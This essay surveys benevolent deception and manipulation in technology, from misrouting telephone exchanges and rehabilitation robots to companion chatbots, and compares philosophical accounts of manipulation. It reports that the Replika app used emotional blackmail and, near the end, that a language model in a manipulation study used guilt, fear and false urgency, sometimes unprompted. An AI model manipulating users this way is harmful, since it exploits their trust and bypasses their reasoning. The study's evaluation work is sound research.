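# Benevolent Deception and Manipulation in the Design of AI and Robotic Products

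## Deception in products and the idea of benevolent deception

In technology design, benevolent deception means leading users to believe something false in the expectation that they will be better off as a result. The company that sells the product may gain too. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) brought the term, already used in medicine, into human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. The examples in this literature range from telephone exchanges to rehabilitation robots, and most are older than today's conversational AI. Robots and chatbots have since widened the subject, because they can mislead people about the machine itself as well as about the world.

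### Four cases

The first electronic telephone exchanges, in the 1960s, sometimes misrouted calls because their hardware failed. According to Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, the engineers chose to let the exchange connect the caller to a wrong number rather than cut the call off or play an error message. Most callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again, and they continued to think of the network as infallible. The magazine got the story from Eytan Adar, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, who learned of it as a student in the 1990s. Toy (1978) reports in *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* that the design objectives for Bell's electronic exchanges allowed them to process at most 0.01 percent of calls incorrectly. The Bell System's No. 1 ESS exchange entered commercial service in 1965, and by 1978 more than 1,000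 of these systems served over 15 million subscribers. If each subscriber made one call a day, the objective would have allowed about 1,500 faulty calls daily, only some of which would have been wrong numbers.

A placebo button does nothing, or at least nothing that the person pressing it wants. Many door-close buttons in lifts and many buttons at pedestrian crossings have no effect, although some light up when pressed. Some office thermostats have a dial that staff can turn, but a central computer sets the temperature regardless. The usual explanation is that people feel better with something to press. Such buttons are common where an automatic system has replaced a manual control.

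A rehabilitation robot can get patients to try harder by understating their performance. People with chronic disabilities often keep making the awkward movements they adopted to compensate. *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation* (Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky, 2007) attributes this to entrenched habit, an exaggerated sense of the task's difficulty, low confidence or fear of failure. To overcome these obstacles, a robot can measure how hard a patient pushes and show her a lower figure, so that she pushes harder to make up the difference. Adar gave a similar example in Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*: a patient who moved his arm 10 degrees yesterday reaches 10 again today, the robot reports 9, and he tries a bit harder and reaches 11. Matsuoka and colleagues had previously used distorted feedback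 to increase strength and range of motion. They then applied it to finger coordination by magnifying people's errors on a screen, but all 51 participants were able-bodied, so the experiment could not show what the technique does for patients.

The last case is the companion chatbot, a conversational AI product that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. When a user says she is going to bed, the chatbot might reply that it will miss her. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) cites earlier research in which the companion app Replika used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and to sell them upgrades. The paper also suggests, as a possible example of justified deception, that a machine trying to talk someone out of suicide might be permitted to say "I will miss you if you die." The wording is almost the same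 in both settings, but the purpose and what the listener stands to lose are different.

### Must deception be intended?

In the broadest sense, to deceive someone is to cause that person to hold a false belief. Deception is wider than lying because a button or a number on a display can cause a false belief without any statement. It is also narrower in one respect, as the philosopher Thomas Carson points out, because deception has to succeed. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but a pedestrian who knows that the crossing button does not work and presses it out of habit has not been deceived.

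The main dispute is over whether deception must be intentional. Carson roughly defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper apply the same requirement to robots in defending Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes give to older people for comfort. Paro can soothe a resident without her believing that it is a real seal, and its makers did not intend her to believe that. Sorell and Draper therefore conclude that Paro involves no deception.

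In her work on lying, Sissela Bok argues that a lie requires an intention to deceive, but that people can also deceive unintentionally. Someone who passes on false information in good faith, because they are tired, confused or misinformed, has not lied but may still deceive the listener. The robot ethicists Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey apply this to machines, focusing on the person who holds the false belief rather than on the maker's intentions. On this view, a resident who comes to think that Paro is fond of her is deceived, whatever the manufacturer intended.

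Sharkey and Sharkey give two sorts of example to support their view that deception does not require intention. The first is animal camouflage. A dark moth on a sooty tree misleads birds without intending to. But its colouring spread because it misleads birds, which is close to a purpose, so someone who thinks deception requires intention could accept the moth as a special case. The second example, the dolls that some care homes give to people with dementia, is harder to set aside. Manufacturers made the dolls as toys for children, but some residents take them for real babies, try to feed them and give up their own beds so that the dolls can sleep. Nothing about the dolls exists to produce that belief, yet it seems odd to deny that these residents are deceived.

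If deception does not require intention, the word covers many more cases. Anyone who thinks that a robot vacuum cleaner dislikes the hallway would count as deceived, because the product helped to cause that false belief. Sorell and Draper complain that their opponents set the threshold too low, which is fair if calling something deception already accuses someone of wrongdoing. Sharkey and Sharkey do not use the word that way. They hold that deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society, and that designers and sellers share the responsibility when they should have foreseen the harm. For Sorell and Draper, deception is wrong when the deceiver uses the false belief to get someone to serve the deceiver's own interests. Both sides could therefore agree that Paro is harmless in a given care home and still disagree about whether it deceives anyone there.

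Babel and colleagues define deception as a deliberate act to change someone's beliefs towards something known to be untrue. They also count human-like design as deception when it presents a product as having agency or selfhood, even if the designer did not intend this. The two statements conflict over whether deception requires intent. The conflict is understandable, because many of the designers they have in mind treat human likeness as an attractive extra and give little thought to what users will conclude from it. A definition that required deliberate intent would exclude most of those designers.

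The dispute makes no difference for the rehabilitation robot, because somebody wrote the code that lowers the number so that the patient would believe it. The telephone exchange is nearly as clear, because its engineers meant to hide a fault, even if callers blaming themselves was only a foreseeable result. The intention requirement gives strange answers for placebo buttons. Suppose that one city installs a button that does nothing, to calm pedestrians, and another automates its traffic lights and neglects to remove the buttons that used to work. On Carson's definition, the first city deceives people and the second does not, though the buttons may be identical and pedestrians draw the same false conclusion from both.

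The chatbot is an even harder case, because probably no employee wrote the sentence about missing the user. A language model generated it, and the company may have aimed only for conversations that users enjoy and return to. If deception requires intention, a critic has to find that intention somewhere in the training data, targets and approvals, and the company can sincerely reply that nobody decided to make users think the software had feelings. Under the broad sense of deception, which doesn't require intention, the critic can ask users what they believe and check whether it is true. This sense seems more workable for products, and intention can be kept for the separate question of blame.

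### Danaher's three conditions and three kinds

The standard definitions also fit machines badly because they depend on the deceiver's intentions and beliefs, and whether a robot has any is one of the things robots allegedly deceive people about. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, tries to avoid this problem by building on an account of conversation from Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell. In their account, conversations have standing norms, usually of truthfulness, though sometimes politeness matters more. If a friend asks what you thought of her poem and you say she must have put a lot of work into it, you are being evasive, but within the norms of that kind of exchange. A speaker deceives by breaking the norms to serve some other agenda. The words need not be false, since an irrelevant truth can distract a listener as well as a lie can.

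Danaher extends this from speech to appearance and behaviour. Robotic deception, on his definition, arises when three conditions hold together:

- a robot uses some signal, such as a statement or a human-like cue;
- the use violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, most often because it is false or misleading;
- this serves an ulterior end, which belongs either to the robot itself or to some third party.

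With the rehabilitation robot, the signal is the number on the display, the expectation is that a measuring device shows what it has measured, and the ulterior end is the patient's recovery. An ulterior end here is any end other than informing the person, and need not be sinister.

The third condition puts Danaher between Carson and the Sharkeys. The signal must serve someone's purpose, but no one need have intended to create a false belief. The definition can therefore cover the chatbot, whose farewell can serve a company's interest in longer conversations even if no one at the company planned it. The forgotten crossing button is harder to classify. The city saves the cost of removing it but gains nothing from the pedestrian's false belief, and the definition does not settle whether that saving counts as an end that the signal serves.

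Danaher sorts robotic deception into three types by what the signal is about. In *external state deception*, the robot misleads someone about the world outside itself. His example is a diagnostic robot that gives a patient a false impression of her health to tempt her into treatment she does not need. In *superficial state deception*, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as affection. In *hidden state deception*, it conceals a capacity or function that it has. The standard example is a social robot that turns its eyes away from a person while a hidden camera keeps recording.

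Danaher wrote about robots, which he defines as having bodies, but his three kinds of deception apply fairly well to other products. The rehabilitation robot is an example of external state deception because it gives a false figure for the patient's own effort. The placebo button, although it is not human-like, fits superficial state deception because it looks like a working control but does nothing. A chatbot that says it will miss its user also fits this category if it has no such feeling. Danaher argues, however, that most superficial state deception is not really deception, because behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of an inner state. The telephone exchange fits two categories. It misled callers about their own dialling, which is external to the machine, and it concealed its own fault, which is close to hidden state deception even though a fault is hardly a capacity.

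One product can also combine several kinds of deception. A chatbot that professes affection while storing what the user confides for use in marketing would signal a feeling it doesn't have and also conceal one of its functions. Danaher objects to critics who treat both as dishonest human likeness, since either can occur without the other. He considers hidden state deception by far the more serious of the two, and a form of betrayal. He considers external state deception important in practice but unremarkable in theory, because a robot that misleads someone about the world should be subject to the same rules as a human who does so. A physiotherapist who subtracted a degree from every reading would raise the same moral question as a machine that did.

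His definition requires an ulterior end but does not specify whose, and Danaher treats that as a question to ask in every case. He names it after *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play by Edmond Rostand in which Cyrano writes love letters for the handsomer Christian to send to Roxane. Roxane falls in love with a man who does not exist, because Christian is a front for Cyrano's wit and desires. The Cyrano question about a robot is whose motives its signals really serve. For the rehabilitation robot, there are at least three possible answers: the patient, the clinic that needs her bed or her appointment slot, and the manufacturer that wants good results to advertise. The chatbot's "I will miss you" is in the first person, but the company, which the sentence does not mention, has the clearest stake in the user's return.

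### "Good design is honest"

The German industrial designer Dieter Rams included honesty among the ten principles of good design that he set down in the 1970s. Shelley (2017), in *Is honesty always the best policy in design?*, quotes Rams's principle that an honest design does not make a product "more innovative, powerful or valuable than it really is" or make promises that the product cannot keep.

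Adar and colleagues reply to the maxim by observing that deception exists throughout HCI research and practice. This alone does little to refute the maxim, since a sound rule can be widely broken. Their main complaint is that the stigma attached to deception, which they agree is often deserved, has led researchers to focus only on malicious deception, so hardly anyone has studied the cases where deception helps. Adar told Pacific Standard that designers constantly make decisions about deception and transparency without a good understanding of how to make them. To address this, the paper offers a model adapted from criminology and a set of design principles drawn from examples. Its abstract closes by quoting HCI researcher Gilbert Cockton, who holds that traditional disciplines deliver truth, while "the goal of HCI is to deliver value."

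The argument depends mostly on its last step. If a designer's job is to deliver value to people, honesty is one means among several, and a design that helps more by misleading may be the better design. Rams would not have accepted this conclusion, but his reasons for requiring honesty leave more room for it than the rule itself does. According to Shelley, Rams objected to dishonest design because good design means putting users' priorities ahead of designers', and because dishonesty is a shortcut past the painstaking work that good design takes. A robot that under-reports force to speed a patient's recovery breaks Rams's rule but arguably still puts the patient's priorities first.

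The charge of taking a shortcut has to be judged case by case, and it is weak against the telephone engineers. Toy describes exchanges with duplicated processors, designed with reliability as the first priority and cost as the second. In the No. 1 ESS, both processors ran in step while circuits compared their outputs for errors. The engineers hid the faults that remained after a great deal of honest work. A lift company that installs a button that does nothing is harder to defend, since it could install one that works.

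Adar has collected hundreds of examples, and the ones Pacific Standard reports serve different purposes. Some cover up a failure. When Netflix's servers were overloaded, the service replaced its personal recommendations with a list of popular films without announcing the change. Others improve user input. Some speech-recognition software sounded more human than it was so that users would speak normally instead of in the halting tones many people adopt with machines. Signs at amusement parks overstate the waiting time, so the queue feels shorter than expected. Coin-counting machines in shops are rumoured to take longer than they need because customers distrusted a fast count. The magazine's own opening example is a fake bus stop outside a home for the elderly in Düsseldorf. Residents with dementia who wander off, trying to get home, sit there to wait, and after a while someone invites them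 back inside.

Some items on the list are barely deceptions. Pacific Standard counts the computer desktop, with its folders and its bin, as perhaps the most familiar deception, because it hides a mass of code behind a simple picture. But few people believe that their computer contains a bin, and under Carson's test of success, a picture deceives only if it leaves someone with a false belief. If every simplification counted as deception, honest software would be impossible and the maxim would forbid everything. The robot's false reading is different because it works only if the patient believes it.

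### When the company gains too

Definitions of benevolent deception differ. Adar and colleagues define it in their abstract as "deception aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". Pacific Standard, reporting on the same work, describes it as deception that benefits the user, and contrasts it with malevolent deception, which "benefits a system owner at the expense of the user". The magazine's examples of malevolent deception are advertisements that trick people into clicking when they want to close them, and privacy settings so confusing that people share more than they intend. Designers call these dark patterns, meaning interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.

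The magazine clearly contrasts the user's gain with the owner's. The abstract includes both gains and, on a strict reading, requires both, which would exclude a charity that built the robot at a loss. *Computationally Mediated Pro-Social Deception* (Van Kleek, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2016) also links the two, citing the paper for deceptions that benefit "both systems' designers and end-users". The more useful definition requires a benefit to the user, whether or not the developer gains. The word "aimed" also matters, because a product may deceive people by accident and do them good, but it is benevolent only if somebody meant to benefit them.

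Deceptions that benefit only the user or only the owner are easy to judge. Those in most commercial products benefit both, and a small benefit to the user is a poor guide unless we know what it is being compared with. The caller who reached a wrong number lost a few seconds and redialled. An error message would have taken about as long, and she would have known that the fault was not hers and that her telephone company's equipment made mistakes. Bell kept a reputation for reliability that an honest design would have slightly damaged. A stranger also had to get up to answer the phone, an inconvenience that neither definition covers because the stranger was not the person deceived. The design was kind to callers compared with dropping the call without explanation, but it looks more like public relations when compared with a plain apology.

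The rehabilitation robot fares better in the same comparison with an honest alternative, provided the technique works. The alternative is to give the patient a correct reading and perhaps some encouragement, but the method assumes that a patient with a fixed idea of her limits will do less if she sees a correct reading. If she recovers sooner and the manufacturer sells more robots as a result, the manufacturer profits by helping her rather than by making her worse off.

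Even benevolent deception raises the question of who decides what counts as a benefit. Adar told Vice that software that gave false journey times to cure a user's lateness would be "ethically questionable" if the company alone had decided what kind of person the user should be. It would be more acceptable if the user had chosen to become punctual and wanted the help. But permission tends to make the deception less effective, because someone who has asked for false times knows they are false and has to pretend otherwise. Adar thinks some people could manage this. A patient who learned that the robot misstated its readings might also pretend, or might stop believing any of them. Adar's general advice for all the examples in the collection is that transparency and honesty are usually best.

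When a companion chatbot tells a lonely user that it will miss her, she may find real comfort in the thought, and the company keeps a subscriber. But on a night when she would be better off going to sleep, the same message still benefits the company and may no longer benefit her. When a false belief steers a person's behavior in this way, critics often call it manipulation, meaning influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that most people think is wrong.

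## What makes an influence manipulative

A chatbot's "I will miss you" is neither a threat nor an argument, but that alone does not make it manipulative, because the same is true of many harmless influences. Few people would call it manipulative to dress up for a job interview, for example, even though a good suit gives an employer very little reason to think well of the wearer. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026), separates the identification question of which influences are manipulative from the evaluation question of when and why manipulation is wrong.

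The philosopher Allen Wood argues that the word "manipulation" should describe facts about a situation, which can then serve as reasons to condemn it. If manipulation were instead defined as wrongful influence, we would have to decide whether a product wrongs its users before we could say whether it manipulates them, and the charge of manipulation would add nothing. Most philosophers agree with Wood, although many still want a definition that helps explain why the word is usually a criticism.

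Two examples help to compare the definitions. In the first, from *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* by the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024), a digital health assistant looks through a user's recent purchases and displays the message "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." For the second, suppose the same app also takes food orders and lists the lower-calorie dishes first by default. The user could change the sorting in the settings, but she never notices that there is anything to change. In both cases the company wants her to eat better.

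### Bypassing reason

Many people think of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. The clearest example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that real subliminal advertising almost certainly has nothing like this power, so the clearest example of the definition is largely hypothetical.

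Taken literally, the definition leaves out most ordinary manipulation, because people who give in to a guilt trip or constant nagging are still thinking about what to do. A looser version counts any influence that works by non-rational means, but it also covers influences that aren't manipulative, such as wearing a suit to an interview, showing graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, or making a moral appeal that asks someone to imagine being on the receiving end. One could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational, but deciding which ones is close to the original question. Klenk adds the example of testimony, where people routinely believe a credible speaker without weighing the evidence and without being manipulated.

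The shame message is therefore manipulative only on the looser version, since the user reads it and can decide that the meal was fine. The default fits the definition better, because she thinks about the dishes but not about how their order affects her choice.

Some recent accounts still define manipulation in terms of reason but no longer require that it bypass reason. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to reason so that she responds badly to the reasons she has. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. The second possibility fits the default well, since the user may end up with the healthier dish because it was at the top of the list. Such accounts need to specify which reasons matter, which is difficult because what would benefit a person, what she believes would benefit her and what morality requires can all differ.

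### Hidden influence and nudges

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential definition in writing on technology. It defines manipulation as hidden influence that intentionally and covertly steers someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is hidden if its target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both open. A mugger, for example, wants the victim to know about the gun. The definition also explains why people feel played when they discover that someone has manipulated them.

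It is less clear what has to be hidden. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes the prompts that Uber showed to drivers who tried to log off, such as a notice that they were $10 away from making $330. The drivers could all read the notice, but they may not have realised that it relied on a known tendency to keep working towards a goal, even an arbitrary one. Klenk asks whether the hidden element should be the aim, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. If it is the last of these, all unlabelled AI-written text would count as manipulation.

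The standard objection is that some manipulation is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, discusses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels, though his tactic is obvious to everyone. Subscription services that make cancelling slow and tiresome are another example, since customers usually know what the company is doing to them.

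Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the tactic and failed. They argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. That may be true of some guilt trips, but Janice's father doesn't need to hide what he is doing, and knowing why a cancellation page is slow doesn't make it faster. A defender could call the slow page an obstacle rather than manipulation, but it is harder to say that about Janice's case.

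Klenk also objects that, on this definition, manipulation disappears as soon as the target notices it. Whether a salesman has manipulated a customer would then depend on how alert the customer was, and the obvious remedy would be to train customers rather than restrain salesmen. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this by distinguishing attempts from successes, as we do with deception, where a failed attempt is still open to blame. In practice, though, a company accused of hidden influence could still publish a notice about it and carry on.

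The health app's shame message is not manipulative on this account because its influence is open, although the user may not know that the app has read her purchase history. The default menu order is manipulative if she could not easily have found out about it. If a label above the menu read "sorted by calories", the influence would not be hidden in the required sense, even if she never looked at the label.

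The default is also a nudge, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for a subtle change in how a choice is presented that steers people towards a better option without forcing them. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level. Susser and colleagues think that whether a nudge is manipulative depends on whether it is hidden and whether it exploits people's biases or corrects them. By this test, nutrition labels are not manipulative but the cafeteria display plausibly is, though they add that it may still be justified if it does enough good.

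Defenders of nudges often point out that some influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put its food somewhere. A surgeon also has to describe an operation in some way, and patients seem more willing to have one with a 90 percent survival rate than one with a 10 percent fatality rate. In reply, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a crowded underground train on which passengers are bound to bump into one another. A man on his way to a job interview uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump, though the example doesn't show that every deliberate arrangement is objectionable. An app that lists dishes has to put them in some order, but it can also tell the user what that order is.

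### Trickery

Noggle's account, first published in 1996, treats manipulation as similar to deception but broader. It holds that beliefs should be true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, is the model case, because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and unfounded jealousy. The account also covers guilt trips that produce more guilt than the situation calls for.

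The trickery account has trouble with manipulation that involves no trick. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a husband who cooks badly and threatens to hurt himself unless his wife eats his food. He may have no interest in changing her beliefs or feelings, so long as she eats. Klenk also imagines a politician who wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment, a cause she does not care about. This second example is weaker because the voters presumably acquire a false belief about her sincerity, which a defender of the trickery account can point to.

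Another problem is whose standards count. Noggle chose the influencer's, by analogy with lying, which depends on what the liar believes to be true. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, tests this choice with the example of Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon can lie to people, flatter them and frighten them without leading them away from what he considers ideal for them, so under Noggle's account he never manipulates anyone. Werner's argument is about individuals, but it also applies to companies. If a firm's staff sincerely believed that people were always better off using its app, then under Noggle's account the firm could never manipulate them into staying. According to Werner, Noggle later suggested that objective standards might be better for questions of public policy, such as which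 nudges to allow in health care.

By the influencer's standards, the shame message is manipulative only if its designer thinks shame is the wrong response to a meal, or that the message will cause too much shame. A designer who thinks overeating is shameful would be giving sincere, if unpleasant, moral advice. The default is probably not manipulative, because a designer who believes calories deserve more attention is directing the user's attention where he thinks it belongs.

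### Pressure, and attempts to combine the accounts

A different approach places manipulation on a scale of pressure, between rational persuasion and coercion. In an early example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail fit this account easily. Iago does not, since he puts no pressure on Othello. Most defenders of the account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. The shame message is a mild case, because it makes the user feel bad about her choice, while the default puts no pressure on her.

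Manipulation can be defined as either trickery or pressure, roughly as Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. Kenton and colleagues adopted a similar list for AI language agents in 2021, adding the bypassing of reason. Klenk objects that such a list inherits the faults of its items. If "hidden influence" is too broad by itself, it is still too broad as one item on a list. The items also call for different remedies. A disclaimer might deal with a hidden influence but would not help a user under pressure, so a team told to design a "non-manipulative" product would have to ask which kind of manipulation was meant.

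Noggle's latest proposal, from 2025, is that trickery and pressure both lead people to make mistakes. Trickery leads them into faulty beliefs or feelings, and pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement. The claim about pressure is not obviously right, because the patient who takes the drug to keep her doctor friendly may have sensibly judged that the relationship was worth it.

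Others doubt that any definition will work. Shlomo Cohen argues that an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a machine. Barnhill suggests finding the particular feature that made someone complain of manipulation and asking whether it is objectionable. That feature might be the insult or the use of purchase records in the shame message, or the lack of any notice in the case of the default.

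### Careless influence

Klenk puts the defining feature in how the manipulator chooses a method. On his account, someone manipulates another person if two conditions hold:

- the manipulator aims to get that person to do, think or feel something by some method;
- the manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called this carelessness, but later changed the term to indifference because manipulation is often carefully planned. The manipulator may even care a great deal whether the reasons exist. Parents can be certain that a child has good reason to go to bed and still use whatever gets her there fastest, without trying to show her that reason. Klenk counts this as manipulation but suspects it is often permissible.

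The account treats open and hidden influence in the same way. Janice's father may believe that New York is dangerous, but repeating how frightened he will be does little to show Janice that it is. The cafeteria manager puts food at eye level because this changes what people take, and it would do so whether or not the food was good for them. Whether the health app's methods are manipulative also depends on why the company chose them. The shame message contains no information about the meal. If the company uses it because users who feel ashamed order less, it is manipulative. So is a default chosen only because people tend to order from the top of a list. Listing each dish's salt content could have a similar effect on orders while showing the user why she might want to change what she orders.

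The main objection is that far too much counts as manipulative, including a large share of ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this and replies that the word need not imply wrongdoing. The reply is consistent, but if most sales talk is manipulative and much of it is harmless, we learn little from finding that a product manipulates its users until we have also answered the evaluation question.

### How the verdicts differ

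The table applies each account to the two examples. The verdicts follow from the definitions. Klenk uses the shame message to show why criteria are necessary, but does not test every account on it.

| Account | "You should be ashamed of yourself" | The unnoticed default |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only on the looser version | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if the user could not easily have discovered it |
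| Trickery | Only if the designer thinks the shame is misplaced or excessive | No, if the designer thinks calories deserve the attention |
| Pressure | Yes | No |
| Careless influence | Yes, if the company chose it only because it works | Yes, if the company chose it only because it works |

A company that adopted the hidden-influence definition would keep the shame message and label the default. Under the pressure definition, it would remove the message and leave the default unlabeled. The trickery and carelessness accounts both assume that some designer had something in mind, and they depend on what it was, which users and regulators generally can't see.

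### When no one intends the influence

That assumption often fails for software. Many companies use A/B testing, in which different users see different versions of a page or message and the company keeps the version that gets the best results. Klenk notes that some tools now run the test and adopt the winning version automatically. Suppose the health app tests hundreds of messages and keeps those followed by the fewest takeaway orders. The shame message might win without anyone at the company having written or read it. Accounts that require an intention to trick the user, or to hide something from her, then face the same difficulty as definitions of deception that require intent.

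The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out several possible responses. One could drop the requirement of intention, or keep it and deny that such software manipulates anyone, but the entry predicts that many people will dislike both options. One could say that the software manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely like manipulation. One could also relax the requirement about the designer's intentions, so that failing to take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour is sufficient.

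People also seem able to manipulate others without intending to manipulate them. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only to aim to get someone to do something and to be reckless about how. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who have neglected her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan may be manipulating them without consciously meaning to.

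Klenk's account covers the tested message more directly, because indifference does not require a plan to mislead. The company wanted fewer takeaway orders and used test results to choose the message. The test did not measure whether a message helped users understand their diet, so the choice was indifferent to that. Klenk also allows a reading based on a feature's function, which requires no human intention. If a "watch next" button's function is to keep people watching rather than to show them reasons to watch, the button is manipulative even if nobody thought about the matter.

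This leaves the problem of finding out what a feature is for. Using the meditation app Headspace as an example, Klenk suggests asking whether the designers would have chosen the same notifications even if these had revealed no reasons for being mindful. By his definition, "yes" points to manipulation, though his wording of the test attaches that verdict to "no", apparently by mistake. For generative AI, he proposes comparing the system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A large difference would suggest indifference.

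A company could try this with the health app by running the test again and scoring each message on how well users could afterwards explain what was wrong with the meal. If the shame message lost, that would be fairly good evidence that the first test had not selected it for how well it revealed reasons. The comparison is harder for a general chatbot because there is no agreed measure of how well it reveals reasons. Klenk also concedes that generative AI might be manipulative by nature, since it produces text without regard to truth or reasons. If so, the definition would not help tell a good product from a bad one.

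### When manipulation is wrong, and why

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Nearly everyone would allow this, but for different reasons. On one view, manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed. On another, it is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that we presume it is wrong, but if that presumption is defeated, it isn't wrong at all. The difference matters if the interrogator could have learned the bomb's location honestly. On the first view he should have done so, but on the second he may have had no moral reason to.

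Baron combines the two, holding that bluffing in a game is not wrong at all but that outside such settings manipulation usually counts against an action, sometimes decisively. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since people constantly use non-rational influence to put one another at ease. His definition of manipulation includes such kindnesses, which shows how much the answer to the identification question can determine the answer to the evaluation question.

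Harm only partly explains why manipulation is wrong. If it were the whole explanation, manipulation that helped its target could not be wrong at all, and hardly anyone defends that view. A user whom an app has shamed into a better diet can still object to having been shamed.

Another common answer is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to run her own life. The entry has a difficult case for this answer too. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems to have supported her autonomy, yet it would still have been better to find an honest way. One reply is that he undermined her autonomy briefly to protect it in the long run. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) argues that a person can be fully autonomous while someone manipulates her. If that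 is right, researchers would need to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy rather than assume it does.

A third group of answers appeals to respect. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Renzo extends this to manipulation for the target's own good. In Renzo's view, even if I want only what you want, I am imposing that end on you instead of leaving you free to decide whether and how to pursue it. An appeal to respect explains what might be wrong with the health app better than an appeal to harm does, because the objection applies even if the user's diet improves and she is glad of it.

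Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong. In her view, wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right. On this view, a critic of the shame message would have to name the right it infringes, which might concern the user's purchase records. Sunstein, by contrast, proposes a legal right against manipulation itself.

### Definitions and tests in current AI research

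Researchers who test AI models have to choose a definition of manipulation before philosophers have agreed on one. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the boundary between manipulation and other forms of persuasion as contested. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study published in March, defines persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour. It defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and deception as a special case of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes false beliefs. The study treats "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" as the same thing. On this view, the process of manipulation always does some harm because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation, whether or not the outcome is also harmful.

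Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first said what they thought of a public policy, how they would divide an investment between two funds, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then read a set of one-sided information cards. The rest discussed the subject with the model, which the researchers had covertly instructed to argue for one side. They also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to deceive anyone or make up information in the other half. Afterwards participants gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by giving up part of their bonus payment.

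A second AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of the first model's responses when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it was given only the goal. The second figure is more relevant to product design, because many commercial chatbots have a goal but no instruction to manipulate.

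Conversations with more cues were not reliably more influential. In the policy studies, both kinds of conversation influenced people more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly. The model had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. In health, when it was not instructed to manipulate, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. People were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear. Such appeals may backfire, or the model may have resorted to them with people who were already resisting; the correlations are consistent with both explanations.

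In the experiment, the model sometimes used manipulative tactics that nobody had asked for. It is less clear whether those tactics worked, because people who changed their minds may have been responding to good arguments in the same conversation. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy."

Counting cues is also a rough way to identify manipulation. The definition requires a deliberate attempt to get around someone's reasoning, but the count looks only for certain kinds of wording, without settling what an AI model intends. Klenk had already warned against relying on wording alone, since "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. The count would probably include the health app's shame message as an appeal to guilt, but it would miss the default, which has no wording. Akbulut and colleagues also treat changes to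 the setting of a choice as nudging, which they distinguish from manipulation.

Their treatment of deception matters more for products that mislead people for their own good. If deception is always manipulation, and the process of manipulating someone always does some harm, then a rehabilitation robot that deliberately understates a patient's strength manipulates her and does her some wrong, even if the deception helps her recover sooner.

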